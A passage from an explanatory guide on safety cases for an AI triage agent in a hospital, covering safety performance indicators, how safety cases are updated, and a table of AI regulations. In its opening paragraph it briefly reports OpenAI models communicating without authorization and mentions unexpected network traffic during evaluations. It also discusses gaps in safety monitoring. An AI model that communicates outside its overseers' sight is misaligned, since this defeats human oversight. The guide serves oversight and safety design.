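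A signal is of little use if nobody has to act on it. In a follow-up letter to Anthropic, Rep. Casar's office cites OpenAI's admission that one of its teams saw models communicating without authorization as early as late May 2026, but that nobody escalated the significance of what the team had seen. The office also asks whether anyone at Anthropic or its testing partner Irregular noticed unexpected network traffic in some of Anthropic's evaluations before 23 July. The deadlines and owners in the hospital's table are meant to stop a bad reading from sitting in a log that everyone assumes someone else has read.

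### Safety performance indicators

A hospital could collect dozens of measurements like these without knowing which ones affect its safety claim. Engineers who work on self-driving vehicles address this problem with safety performance indicators, which are measurements with thresholds, each tied to a particular claim in the safety case. Crossing a threshold is evidence that the claim is false, even if nobody has been hurt. The idea is prominent in UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles that Philip Koopman helped to write.

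The agent's average reply time is a useful performance figure, but no safety claim depends on it, so it is not a safety performance indicator. These would be:

- **For an assumption:** the number of hours in which the checker returned fewer than 99% of its verdicts within five minutes.
- **For the main claim:** the number of urgent patients who waited more than 30 minutes for a nurse, estimated from a weekly sample of messages that nurses sort by hand.

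The second is slower and more expensive, but unlike the first, it can reveal that the register is missing an assumption. This is the case if patients are waiting too long while every assumption in the register still appears to be true. Perhaps nurses are calling patients on time but from a withheld number that many people don't answer.

The threshold has to match the claim. According to the register, the checker will meet its target "in every hour of the contract year", so one bad hour makes the assumption false. If the hospital's managers would accept one bad hour, they should rewrite the assumption, for example as 99.9% of hours, which allows about nine bad ones a year. They should do this before launch, because a team that loosens a threshold after crossing it will find it hard to tell whether the old threshold was too strict or the system has become less safe.

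Because people choose indicators by reading the safety case, the indicators can miss risks it leaves out. Anthropic's February report didn't treat the contractors' platforms as a source of risk, so nobody working from that report would have thought to measure them. Matching replies with verdicts is less prone to this problem, because it starts from everything the system sent.

### Updating the safety case

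In *Dynamic Safety Cases for Frontier AI* (2024), Carmen Cârlan, Francesca Gomez and colleagues proposed connecting the indicators to the safety case's argument. Their software tracks which claims depend on which measurements. When a measurement crosses its threshold, the software marks the affected claims so that people can revise them. They demonstrated the method on a template for a safety case about cyberattacks, which shows that it can be applied but does not show that it makes a live system safer.

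The hospital could do much of this with a spreadsheet. Each claim would have one of three labels:

- **Supported:** the evidence is current and every indicator is within its threshold.
- **In doubt:** an indicator has crossed its threshold, some evidence has expired, or something the claim depends on has changed. The owner has a week to settle it.
- **False:** the agent goes into the degraded mode for that claim until someone fixes the problem or the hospital narrows the claim.

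A week would be too long if patients could be harmed in the meantime, so any doubt about whether messages are being checked should put the agent straight into its degraded mode. Evidence should also expire: the hospital might accept the results of a drill for six months, and a test of the checking model only until the vendor changes the model. Some changes, such as a new message channel, a new supplier or the departure of an assumption's owner, should put a claim in doubt before any indicator moves.

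Someone also has to tell the people who relied on the old version. Anthropic's gap ended in April 2026, but the corrected rating came out on 14 August, so anyone relying on the February report had the wrong rating for about four more months. In May, Anthropic revised its procedure for updates between regular reports, but that procedure concerns the risks of individual models, and this gap was in a platform. Outside reviewers were unlikely to speed up the correction. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can request an external review of a risk report but had not done so for the August one. Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed only the section on misalignment.

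Anthropic still deserves credit for publicly correcting an earlier safety rating. The company says it disclosed these failures partly so that other developers would look for the same gaps.

### What the law requires

Few laws on AI mention infrastructure directly. The table separates binding law from voluntary guidance, as of December 2026.

| Rule | Status | Who it covers | What it requires or recommends on dependencies |
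|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Binding; original start date 2 August 2026, which the Commission proposed to postpone | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Resilience to errors and faults, including faults in the system's surroundings |
| EU general-purpose AI code | Voluntary; published July 2025 | Model developers that sign it | Monitoring after release; updated reports when the reasons for accepting a risk weaken |
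| California SB 53 | Binding since 1 January 2026 | Developers of frontier models, with more duties for large ones | A published framework that the developer follows; incident reports within 15 days |
| New York RAISE Act | Binding from 1 January 2027 | Large frontier developers | A published framework; incident reports within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | Binding from the start of 2027; audits from 2028 | Large frontier developers | An independent audit every year |
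| EU DORA | Binding since 17 January 2025 | Banks, insurers and other financial firms | A register of technology suppliers, contract terms, exit plans and yearly continuity tests |

Article 15 of the EU AI Act comes closest to the subject of a safety case like the hospital's. It requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. Providers may achieve this with redundancy, "which may include backup or fail-safe plans", so the article does not require a backup. An agent that sorts patients' messages by urgency could count as high-risk, because the Act's list of high-risk systems includes those for emergency patient triage. Organisations that use a high-risk system also have duties, including monitoring it and assigning human oversight to people with the necessary training and authority.

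In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules until as late as December 2027 for systems on that list and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. A hospital in the EU should check the start date in the current version of the Act before planning around either date.

The code for general-purpose models is guidance that developers can choose not to sign, although Anthropic mentions it alongside SB 53 and the RAISE Act as an example of governments starting to require published frameworks. The duties behind the code are binding and have applied since August 2025. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce severe risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks. A developer that doesn't sign the code must show in some other way that it meets these duties.

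SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own published frameworks, so its effect on infrastructure depends on what they wrote. A promise to monitor models around the clock would bind a developer more tightly than a promise of "appropriate" monitoring. The duty to report incidents would probably not have covered a gap like Anthropic's, where missing classifiers led to no known harm, because the law defines a critical safety incident mainly by deaths, injuries and other serious harm, or by a model deceiving its developer in a dangerous way. SB 53 also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but it excuses those made reasonably and in good faith, which would usually protect a developer that didn't know a classifier was off.

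New York's law has a shorter deadline for reporting incidents. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) gives the maximum fine for a first violation as $1 million. Illinois's law may do more to expose coverage gaps because it requires audits. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes this requirement as the first in any US state. Whether an audit finds a gap like Anthropic's will depend on whether the auditor asks for counts of requests served and requests screened, or only reads the company's screening policy.

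DORA, the Digital Operational Resilience Act, contains the most specific rules, although it was not written for AI and doesn't cover hospitals. A bank must keep a register of its contracts with technology suppliers and assess whether it depends too heavily on any one of them. Its contracts must state where the supplier will provide the service and process data, and require the supplier to give notice before changing those locations. For important functions, the bank needs a plan for leaving the supplier and must test its continuity plans at least once a year. A hospital could copy most of this into its own assumption register and contracts.

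The hospital should adapt DORA's rules, which are largely about keeping financial services running. A bank could have an excellent plan for keeping its AI agent online when a supplier fails without asking whether the agent's monitor would also stay online. The hospital needs to test for that in its yearly exercise and check that every message channel opened since the last exercise passes through the checker.
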